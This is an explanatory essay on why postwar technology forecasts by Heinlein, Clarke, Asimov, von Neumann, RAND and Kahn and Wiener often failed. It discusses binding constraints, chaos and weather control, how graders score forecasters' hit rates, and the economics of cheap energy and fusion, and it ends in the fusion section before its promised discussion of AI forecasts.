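# Why mid-twentieth-century technology predictions failed, and what that implies for forecasts of advanced AI

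## What was predicted, and how a forecast misses a constraint

In the quarter-century after the Second World War, scientists, engineers and science-fiction writers published many forecasts about technology, often with dates. They expected nuclear-powered aircraft, flying cars, colonies on the Moon, robots that clean the house, control of the weather, and energy so cheap that nobody would meter it. Much of this did not arrive on time and some of it still has not arrived, though progress in communications and computing often exceeded the forecasts. People who doubt current forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this record, because those forecasts also rest largely on extending trends. The value of this comparison depends on why the older forecasts were wrong.

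### The forecasters

The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew up a list of predictions in 1950, which *Galaxy* magazine printed in 1952 as "Where To?". It included travel at a thousand miles an hour for a cent a mile, a telephone small enough for a handbag, and the exploration of the whole solar system by 2000. Heinlein explained his method by drawing a rising curve of human achievement and arguing that it should be extended upwards, ever more steeply.

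The mathematician John von Neumann published *Can We Survive Technology?* in the June 1955 issue of *Fortune*, while he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His argument was political, that technology had outgrown the size of the Earth and of its states. Its premises include forecasts that energy "may be free" in a few decades and that people will intervene in the climate.

Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* appeared in 1962 and included a chart of dated predictions. Some later accounts date the chart to 1958, which is probably too early, since the blurb on Goodreads' *Profiles of the Future* page dates the underlying essays to 1959 to 1961. According to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, Clarke expected fusion power by 1990, colonies on other planets by 2000 and control of gravity by 2050, and the fast start of the space race misled him. He was also deliberately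 bold because experts had often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them, as he describes in the chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints. In 1963 The Harvard Crimson's review *The Shape of the Future* likewise called most recent predictions "unaccountably timid" in retrospect. So these forecasters were partly correcting for the excessive caution they had seen in others.

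Isaac Asimov toured the New York World's Fair for the *New York Times* and guessed in *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (1964) what a fair would show fifty years later. He predicted that fission would supply well over half of humanity's power, that the Moon would have colonies, and that robots would be "neither common nor very good". Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative For 1964* points out that popular futurism had already promised every item, and that nearly all of them appear in *The Jetsons*, a television cartoon of 1962–63. Several people who all predicted Moon colonies were drawing on one shared picture of the future, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

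The most systematic attempt came from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked largely for the US military. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires without meeting, receive a summary of the answers with some of the reasons, and then answer again. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for six panels (science, population, automation, space, war, and weapons). Eighty-two replied, 35 of them RAND staff, over four rounds about two months apart. For each development, the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening, then published the median and quartiles. The combined forecast for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. Gordon and Helmer conceded that such a study could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to stick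 to "occurrences which can be extrapolated from the present".

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research group, listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. They projected long-run trends into a "surprise-free" future and then wrote variations on it. Kahn was known for such scenarios, but Time's essay *The Futurists* describes the whole field's basic tool as extrapolation from the past and present.

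### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation means predicting a quantity by assuming that its past rate of change continues. Asimov's essay happens to contain a clean case. In 1964 the world had about 3 billion people, and the number was doubling every 40 years, so after $t$ years it should be

$$P(t) = 3\ \text{billion} \times 2^{t/40}$$

For 2014, with $t = 50$, this gives 7.1 billion, which is also the figure that Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) reported for the actual population that year. (Asimov himself guessed 6.5 billion, presumably because he expected birth control to slow growth a little.)

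Asimov then extended the same rule over 500 years and found that the whole planet, including the ocean floor, would be as crowded as Manhattan at noon. His arithmetic is correct. At 100,000 people per square mile, the Earth's 197 million square miles would hold about 20 trillion people. A population of 3 billion would reach that number after a little under 13 doublings, or roughly 507 years. Asimov's point was that growth would have to stop long before then.

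Asimov's doubling rule gives a good population estimate at 50 years and an absurd one at 500, and the population figures up to 1964 don't show where in between it fails. Finding that out requires other information, such as how much food farmers can grow or how many children people want, but having that information doesn't guarantee a better forecast. RAND's population panel considered food, medicine and birth control, and was right that growth would eventually slow. Yet its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, further from the actual figure of about 6.1 billion than the 5.6 billion given by the doubling rule.

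### What a binding constraint is

A binding constraint is the one limit that decides how far a technology gets, so that improving anything else changes little. In the simplest case the inputs cannot replace one another, and the scarcest input sets the output:

$$Y = \min(a, b, c)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the amounts of output that each input would allow on its own. Take a power company with turbines that can generate 900 megawatts, fuel for 600 and transmission lines that carry 500. Customers get 500. If the company doubles its turbines they still get 500. If it doubles the lines instead, they get 600, and fuel becomes the binding constraint.

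Now suppose the company starts with only 100 megawatts of turbines, has plenty of fuel, doubles the turbines every ten years and never upgrades the lines. Deliveries double every ten years for 23 years, then level off at 500 megawatts, the capacity of the lines. A forecaster in year 20 has two decades of regular data and will predict 800 megawatts for year 30. More data of the same sort would not have helped, because the lines had no effect on deliveries until they were full.

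Real technologies are rarely this rigid. Engineers use less of a scarce input or find a substitute, so the limit slows progress instead of stopping it. Much of the disagreement over particular cases is about how much substitution was possible, and at what price.

### Three ways to miss one

Sometimes the constraint is known but the forecaster doesn't calculate its effect. In 1964 Asimov thought that by 2014 jets of compressed air would lift cars a foot or two off the ground, so that they could cross lawns and water. He gave no figure for the power this takes, though everything needed to estimate it was already known. A car of 1,500 kilograms with an underside of 8 square metres needs the air beneath it to be about 1,800 pascals above atmospheric pressure. Air at that pressure escapes through a one-foot gap around the edge at some 55 metres a second. Replacing it takes roughly 200 kilowatts,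 more than most family cars' engines can deliver, just to keep the car hovering. Two feet of clearance doubles the power needed. Hovercraft need much less because a flexible skirt closes most of the gap, but the skirt brushes the surface, and Asimov wanted no contact.

In other cases the forecaster knows about the obstacle but expects somebody to remove it, and fusion is the standard example. Everybody in the field in the early 1960s knew that nobody could sustain a controlled fusion reaction that gave useful power. Gordon and Helmer's science panel still put controlled fusion power at 1986 (quartiles 1980 and 2000), and Clarke put it at 1990, but neither forecast came true. Asimov was more careful and allowed for only an experimental plant or two by 2014. The nuclear aircraft also belongs in this group, because its designers knew from the start that shielding was heavy.

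This mistake is easier to forgive, because the same optimism often turns out to be justified. *Technological predictions*, Dan Wang's commentary on decades of forecasts from the magazine *Popular Mechanics*, quotes a 1938 item about newspapers that would be sent by radio every morning to a machine in the home. The item said, "Only perfection of certain technical details stand in its way", and something like it did eventually happen. Judging such a forecast requires knowing how fast work on the particular obstacle has been going, because progress in the surrounding field is a poor guide.

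Finally, the constraint may be undiscovered or known to very few people. Household robots are arguably an example, since few people in 1964 suspected how hard ordinary movement would be for a machine.

*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposes judging forecasts by how well they help a planner separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Uncertainty is plainly avoidable when it comes from a calculation nobody has done, and genuine when it comes from a limit nobody has discovered. An obstacle that everyone expects to be overcome is somewhere in between, which is probably why people argue about those cases the most.

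### Weather control

Weather control is the clearest case of an undiscovered limit, and an instructive one because von Neumann argued for it so carefully. Nobody can change how much sunlight reaches the Earth, he reasoned, but small changes can affect how much of it the Earth keeps. He estimated that if the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. Conversely, a microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field could melt it. He judged that such schemes would cost about as much as building a railway system.

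That left what he called the "main difficulty", which was "predicting in detail the effects" of any such intervention. He believed that atmospheric science was rapidly approaching the point where it could do this, and he expected intervention within a few decades. He had some grounds for confidence, since one of his own computers had, according to *Fortune's* editors, already led to new understanding in meteorology.

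RAND's science panel assumed the same order of events, with prediction first and control after it. Its median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and for limited control of regional weather at an acceptable cost 1990, with quartiles at 1987 and 2000. Clarke expected control as well, but much later. A transcription of his chart by tinerj, a member of a pilots' forum, has climate control in 2070. (Copies of the chart disagree by a few years on other items, so the exact date is uncertain.)

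In March 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published "Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow". He studied a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below, with only three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \quad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

Here $x$ is the speed at which the fluid turns over, $y$ is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and $z$ measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The other three letters are constants. The equations contain no randomness. Yet for some values of the constants, two runs that start from almost identical values stay close for a while, then drift apart until they are no more alike than two runs picked at random.

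While the gap between the runs is small, it grows roughly exponentially. If it doubles every $d$ days, starts at $e_0$, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $E$, then the forecast is good for

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Suppose that errors double every two days and that the measurements start out a hundred times better than the useless level. Then $T$ is about 13 days. Instruments ten times better add a little under a week, and a further tenfold improvement adds the same again. A forecast for one particular day a year ahead would need a starting error about $10^{55}$ times smaller than the tolerable one. The two-day figure is only illustrative, and the real atmosphere is less kind than the formula, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. The general lesson survives the details: exponential improvement in instruments and computers buys,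 at best, a steady and modest lengthening of the forecast.

Von Neumann had therefore identified the right obstacle. In one sense he made the ordinary mistake of expecting it to be solved. He could not have known in 1955 that this obstacle, unlike most, cannot be overcome with better measurement and faster machines. Word of Lorenz's result also spread slowly. RAND's panels were still filling in questionnaires in January 1964, ten months after his paper came out, and Smithsonian magazine's *What Isaac Asimov Thought 2014 Would Look Like* mentions that in 1967 *U.S. News* was still predicting weather control by 2000.

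Lorenz's result rules out precise steering of the weather at long range. Nobody can make a change in March to turn a particular hurricane aside in September. Nor could anyone check afterwards whether the change worked, because that would require a reliable forecast of September without it. Repeated small corrections inside the forecast window remain possible in principle, and the atmosphere's sensitivity would help, because small pushes can have large effects. But this would require constant, very dense observation and a way to push in the right places.

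None of this affects cloud seeding, which works over hours on clouds that already exist. The difficulty there is showing that the rain would not have fallen anyway, and von Neumann had already remarked that the results so far were hard to evaluate. Lorenz's result does not rule out crude changes to the average climate either. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January, and a lasting layer of dust in the atmosphere would cool the planet regardless of individual storms. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, researchers mostly gave up the visionary projects in the mid-1970s and turned to ways of restraining global warming, and some of the proposals for blocking sunlight looked "only too feasible". It is hard to say how much of that retreat was due to Lorenz, since large-scale intervention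 also carried obvious political risks.

### Failed, late and unwanted

A forecast can miss its date without having hit a lasting limit. Steering the weather months ahead failed, but the large desert solar stations that Asimov expected by 2014 were late. Scientific American wrote that year that companies were finally building them as economic and political obstacles fell. Other products were possible, but few people wanted them. *Popular Mechanics* in 1962 foresaw wide use of sawdust flour in biscuit dough, and Wang thinks that scientists overestimated the public's enthusiasm for such products. Asimov better anticipated the public's reaction, predicting "considerable psychological resistance" to the imitation turkey made from algae at his imagined fair.

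It can be hard to tell whether a technology failed or people didn't want it. Scientific American blames the missing Moon colonies on a lack of "will, desire or courage", not on technology. But a more expensive project needs more will, so someone who starts from the price of lifting a tonne to the Moon could attribute the same decision to a binding cost constraint.

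## How accurate the predictions were when scored

Several people have graded old forecasts, usually by hit rate, the share of a forecaster's checkable predictions that came true by their date. For long-range forecasts, the hit rates published by independent graders range from close to zero to 76%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between forecasters, but a lot of it comes from differences in the graders' rules.

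### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's list is easier to grade than most old forecasts because its hundred entries share a single deadline. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds in a range of sciences independently mark every forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, a 2 a good one that had materialised, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 a plain miss, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

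When marks are averaged, a forecast can fail even if most judges thought it had come true. If six judges give a 2 and two give a 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails. A forecast can also pass when only half the judges thought it had come true, because four 1s and four 3s average exactly 2. Muehlhauser notes that averaging these marks is technically improper, though he doubts that it changed the overall results much.

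The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. They gave their worst marks to human hibernation (one entry for hours or days, another for months or years), nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence. They differed greatly on how many of the hundred had happened at all, and disagreed most over loosely worded entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

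Andy Hines, a University of Houston futurist who had once worked with Albright, later graded the same list himself. He judged that 49% of the predictions had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% were close. This is a weak check on Albright's result, because Hines already knew it. His grades do show how much the score depends on how near misses are counted, since counting them as hits would have raised his figure to 74%.

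Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better than 45%. They wrote that for each innovation somebody responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. If a forecaster gives the hundred items probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{100}$, the expected number of hits is

$$E[\text{hits}] = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{100}$$

so a forecaster who puts every item at 90% or more should expect at least 90 hits. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" means something like 65 to 90%, but doesn't think it fits. Kahn and Wiener also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so they must have put the main hundred above 83%. For comparison, untrained people answering general-knowledge questions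 of medium or greater difficulty are right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. Part of the shortfall may come from shared assumptions, since one mistake about, say, the price of energy can sink a dozen forecasts together.

The RAND study has to be scored differently because Gordon and Helmer's median dates marked even chances. Even if the panel's judgement had been perfect, about half of the developments should have missed their dates. Fusion, the Moon base and regional weather control all did. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many predictions came true, and gives artificial organs and oral contraceptives as examples. Such examples can't show whether the panel was good, because a good panel and a poor one would each have produced many hits and many misses. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the original contributors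 to a different Delphi study, from 1969, to review their own forecasts. The forecasts turned out to be over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The largest attempt to score individual writers of the period is Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI are worth taking seriously, so he looked for people who had thought reasonably hard about future technology but had not become famous by being right about it. He says he remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked up who they were, and chose those three.

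Arb Research, the firm he worked with, gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and left their fiction out. Its staff searched the files for predictions, and contractors helped to score them. A prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Arb's scorers also judged how hard each prediction had been when its author made it:

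1. already generally known
2. expert consensus
3. speculative, but on trend
4. above trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally used the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

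Karnofsky's tables cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead. The hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number scored either correct or incorrect, so it excludes ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Predictions | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Asimov | What technology could do | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% |
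| Asimov | Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Clarke | All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke | What technology could do | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% |
| Clarke | Difficulty 4 or 5 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein | All | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Heinlein | What technology could do | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| Heinlein | Difficulty 4 or 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. In the text he puts Heinlein "closer to 35%", a little above the figure in the table. Asimov's correct predictions for 2014 include that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Heinlein's include that nobody would achieve time travel.

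The hit rate depends heavily on how ambiguous predictions are counted. Asimov had 14 of these, about a fifth of his total. His hit rate is 35% if they count as misses and 56% if they count as hits.

Clarke's figures are also less useful for studying mid-century predictions because many of his entries in Arb's sheet come from *July 20, 2019*, a book he published in 1986. One entry predicts that nearly every American home would have some kind of video player, and it counts as correct at difficulty 2. Another is a sentence about an imaginary patient who starts "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, and it counts as wrong. Both verdicts are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of what people could foresee in 1960.

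Readers also challenged individual verdicts in the comments on Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb originally marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne command post, but its data collector changed the verdict to ambiguous after a commenter called the prediction a miss. In 1949 Heinlein also wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Arb marked this wrong. The surrounding passage is about old people retiring to the Moon, although the sentence alone looks like a good prediction because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik eight years later. The data collector agreed that most of the entries are very far from questions that resolve cleanly. Turning one of Heinlein's hits into a miss lowers his score by less than two percentage points,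 so disputes of this kind matter only if most of them go in the same direction.

A small test in Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* suggests that they might. Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. Ten of the extracted predictions matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. Its scores were generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement would presumably have been lower without that.

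### Luu's grades

Dan Luu, a software engineer, published a much less favourable review in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. He did not score several others because he found that their predictions were too vague or that too few had come due.

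Luu's grading was generous in one respect, because he gave credit when an event happened for reasons quite different from the forecaster's. But he gave none for getting only the general direction right, and he left out statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whether or not it happens.

The samples behind these percentages can be small. Luu read only about half of *Visions* (1997), and says that Kaku's 3% would become 6% if one prediction that got half credit were given full credit. Those two numbers fit only if Luu graded sixteen to eighteen predictions and none was a complete success, so the 3% is a bad result but an imprecise one.

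Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions have produced very different scores. A widely repeated claim gives him 86%, from 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones out of 147. Luu graded an archived copy of the list cited for that claim and arrived at 7%. Karnofsky describes two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Among the predictions for 2009, true and weakly true ones were about as common as false and weakly false ones. Among those for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one. The longer horizon may explain why the 2019 predictions did worse, but the gap between 86% and 7% comes almost entirely from differences in grading.

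All three of Luu's headline percentages are for predictions from the 1990s or later, so they provide little direct evidence about postwar predictions. The cases in his review closest to that period are Jacque Fresco's *Looking Forward* (1969) and Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Luu found that none of Fresco's predictions that had come due were accurate. Toffler made few concrete predictions, but one was that people would colonise the ocean long before 2000. Luu mainly criticises Toffler for repeatedly identifying trends as important and likely to continue just before they stopped.

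Luu thinks that the better forecasters knew their subject in depth and studied their own mistakes. His leading example is Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about the software industry in 2004. Luu scores them at 4.5 out of 9 as written, or between 7 and 8 if getting the direction right is enough. But he chose Yegge and the other good forecasters from memory, as he acknowledges, and Yegge was mostly looking only five or ten years ahead in his own industry. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. It also found that, contrary to Luu's view, expertise in the particular subject made no difference, while general technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all.

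### One prediction under two standards

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke compared future machines to a Jacquard loom, which weaves complicated patterns from instructions on punched cards or tape. He wrote that "we may one day have machines" that do the same in three dimensions, "organizing solid matter in space from the atoms upwards".

Arb's sheet labels this prediction "3D printing" and marks it correct. Clarke gave no date, so Arb filled in 1997. It rated the difficulty 3, meaning speculative but on trend. The prediction therefore counts as correct in Clarke's overall record and in his record on what technology could do, but it isn't included in the set of difficult predictions.

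Luu's rules would exclude the sentence, because a claim that something "may one day" happen can never turn out false. Without that hedge, the score would depend on how literally the grader read the mention of atoms. A literal grader would mark the prediction wrong, because a typical 3D printer builds objects from layers hundreds of thousands of atoms thick. A grader who thought the main idea was making solid objects from stored instructions would mark it right, and another might give it half a point.

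The difficulty mark is just as debatable. Clarke wrote this around 1960, when there was no trend in 3D printing to extend, so level 5 would be defensible. That mark would make the prediction one of his most impressive hits and raise his rate on difficult predictions from 58% to 60%.

A consistent rule for scoring ambiguous predictions can change the measured accuracy a lot, even if each individual decision changes it little. Suppose two graders agree on what happened to a writer's twenty predictions: four were clearly right, eight were clearly wrong, four were near misses, and four were hedged statements that later events roughly matched. The lenient grader counts the hedged statements as hits and leaves out the near misses, which gives 8 out of 16, or 50%. The strict grader leaves out the hedged statements and counts the near misses as wrong, which gives 4 out of 16, or 25%.

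### What to compare a hit rate with

Even an undisputed hit rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, meaning the rate that an informed person at the time would have expected for the same predictions. If $h$ is the hit rate and $b$ the baseline, a simple measure of skill is

$$S = \frac{h - b}{1 - b}$$

The skill score is 0 for a forecaster who does no better than conventional wisdom and 1 for one who gets everything right. Kahn and Wiener's 45% accuracy gives a skill of about 0.2 if conventional wisdom would have been right 30% of the time, but about −0.4 if it would have been right 60% of the time. Muehlhauser points out that nobody has the data needed to choose between these baselines, such as a 1967 poll of experts on the same hundred innovations. He adds that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that Kahn and Wiener themselves denied that they were trying to predict any particular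 aspect of the future.

A forecaster can get almost any hit rate by choosing what to predict. Someone who makes fifty predictions that are each 95% likely and fifty that are each 1% likely can expect a hit rate of 48% without any foresight. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, mainly, in Luu's view, because he takes the safe side of bets that other people should not have made. Luu adds that someone using this method can never predict a big change until it is already likely. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, has 33 full hits out of 69, or 48%. That is about the same as Clarke's rate at thirty years or more, but it doesn't follow that one year and thirty years are equally easy to foresee. People who publish predictions tend to pick things that are uncertain enough to be interesting, which probably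 explains part of why so many of these rates are close to half.

Arb's difficulty scale is the best available substitute for a baseline, but hindsight may have skewed it. If the scale worked as intended, hit rates should normally fall as difficulty rises. Heinlein's falls very steeply, but Asimov's and Clarke's rise. Asimov and Clarke may really have been better on bold questions. But the scorers knew the outcomes, and it is hard to call a prediction "prescient" after it has failed. Their difficult sets contain only 21 and 24 resolved predictions, respectively, so a few such cases could produce the pattern.

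Karnofsky admits that there is no clear quantitative benchmark and asks readers to look at the predictions and judge for themselves. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. Muehlhauser surveyed the wider literature in 2019 and discussed why such records are so hard to grade. Karnofsky mentions two more studies from that survey, which found overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, but says he can't interpret either number without knowing how hard the predictions were.

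### Where the hits and misses fell

Comparing groups of predictions graded by the same people under the same rules avoids some of these problems. A lenient panel will raise every field's score, but has no obvious reason to raise one much more than the others. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts into nine fields: infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and that no other field exceeded 50%.

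The overall figure of 45% therefore combines two quite different records. If between ten and twenty of the hundred forecasts were about computers and communication, the rest must have averaged between 36% and 41% accuracy.

Some of this gap may still be a difference in difficulty. Businesses were already buying computers in 1967, so predicting that they would use them everywhere was much safer than predicting human hibernation. But the economist John Kay's assessment of the same Hudson Institute forecasts suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. He writes that a person in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyle would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated the change only in electronics. Kay's judgement is informal, but it concerns the direction of the errors, which wouldn't depend much on how easy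 each of Kahn and Wiener's predictions was to get right.

Albright suggests that forecasters look for lasting trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people experiment, which helps keep the trend going. The later section on why computing kept improving covers whether this explains the success in computing.

In the Arb data, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were each less accurate about how technology would interact with the economy or culture than about what it could do. Their hit rates on interaction were 32%, 40% and 19% respectively, calculated by subtracting the predictions about technical capability from each writer's total. For the three together, the hit rate was 35% on interaction and 51% on capability. Wise likewise found that prewar forecasts of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

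In 1986, for example, Clarke predicted that ordinary passengers would be flying at twice the speed of sound in 2019, which Arb marked wrong. Concorde had already been carrying passengers at that speed for ten years when he wrote, so a lack of knowledge about how to build the aircraft does not explain why most travellers stayed below the speed of sound.

Neither division shows what limited a particular technology. Transport and aerospace forecasts could have failed because of weight, fuel, regulation or a lack of customers, and an average for the whole field can't show which. It would be more useful to group predictions by what each technology needed to work, as the engineer J. Storrs Hall did when he rated old predictions by the energy they required.

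## Energy supply that stopped growing

Hall and several other writers think that a single constraint explains most of the failures. They argue that forecasters assumed energy would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, and that this stopped in the 1970s. The fullest version of the argument is Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which he self-published in 2018 and Stripe Press reissued in 2021. The economist Noah Smith recalls in Asia Times that he had reached a similar conclusion before the book came out. The physicist James Kakalios told Big Think that science-fiction writers of the 1950s and 1960s had expected a revolution in energy, with jet packs and flying cars, but the revolution that came was in information. Wang thinks that most of the *Popular Mechanics* predictions from before 1950 came true and that most later ones didn't, except in communications. This is his impression from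 reading an illustrated anthology, not a count. He asks how many of the later predictions failed because nuclear power never became very cheap.

Kakalios points out that chemical bonds limit how much energy a fuel can hold. A kilogram of wood holds about 16 megajoules, coal 24 to 35, and petrol about 46, so the move from wood to petrol did not quite triple the energy per kilogram. A kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules, nearly two million times as much as petrol. Someone writing in 1950, a few years after the first reactors, had good reason to expect the next improvement in fuel to be much larger than the previous ones.

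### Why people expected cheap energy

Electricity had also been getting cheaper. Between 1960 and 1970, its average price for American households fell from 2.6 to 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour while consumer prices in general rose by about 30%, a real fall of about a third.

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". People still disagree about what he meant. His son and his biographer thought he was referring to fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thinks he meant fission, because Strauss repeated the prediction a few days later when asked on television about commercial power from atomic piles. Not everyone in the industry shared his optimism. Guy Suits, General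 Electric's director of research, had warned in the early 1950s that atomic power would be expensive.

Energy that is too cheap to meter need not be free. A company might charge every household a flat fee if an extra unit costs so little that measuring it isn't worth the trouble, as many towns did with water. Nuclear power was a natural candidate because its fuel costs little, but somebody still has to pay for the plant. Roughly, the cost of a kilowatt-hour at the power station is

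$$c = \frac{rK}{8760 f} + v$$

where $K$ is the construction cost per kilowatt of capacity, $r$ is the share of it that the owner must recover each year to repay the investment with interest, $f$ is the fraction of the year's 8,760 hours that the plant effectively runs at full power, and $v$ is the cost of fuel and operation per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a reactor costs \$2,000 per kilowatt, runs 90% of the time, and has to recover 8% a year. Construction alone then adds about 2 cents to every kilowatt-hour, even if the uranium is free. Forecasts of nearly free energy were therefore really forecasts about construction costs, though few of the forecasters put it that way. Von Neumann, for example, compared the energy of the future to "the unmetered air" without estimating what the plants would cost.

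### Fusion

Forecasters expected fusion to keep energy supply growing. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy in 1955, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Clarke expected it by 1990 and RAND's panel by 1986, as described in the first section.

The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make helium and a neutron. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, at which point it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The neutron escapes with four fifths of the energy and the helium nucleus keeps the rest, which can heat the plasma. The reaction sustains itself when this heating at least matches the heat that leaks out:

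$$\frac{n^2}{4}\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{3nT}{\tau}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, $T$ is the temperature in units of energy, and $\tau$ is the confinement time, meaning the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. $E_\alpha$ is the energy of the helium nucleus, and $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. Multiplying both sides by $4T\tau/(n\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha)$ gives a condition on the product of density, temperature and confinement time:

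$$nT\tau \;\ge\; \frac{12\,T^2}{\langle\sigma v\rangle E_\alpha}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at around 160 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature, a plasma with $10^{20}$ nuclei per cubic metre, much thinner than air, must hold its heat for about two seconds. A laser can instead compress the fuel to enormous density, and then less than a billionth of a second is enough.

John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out an early version of this condition in 1955, so specialists knew roughly what they needed at about the time Bhabha made his prediction. But they did not know how quickly a plasma would lose heat. They could calculate the heat lost through ordinary collisions between particles, but turbulence and instabilities carried it out much faster. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion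 from heat alone, but had to withdraw the claim within months.

Progress after that was fast. The product of density, temperature and confinement time rose by a factor of more than 10,000 between the Soviet tokamaks (ring-shaped magnetic machines) of the late 1960s and the best machines of the mid-1990s. It doubled about every two years, a rate comparable with that of computer chips over the same period. But fusion can't supply electricity to customers until the plasma passes the threshold, and the next step required a much larger machine. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is now due to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039.

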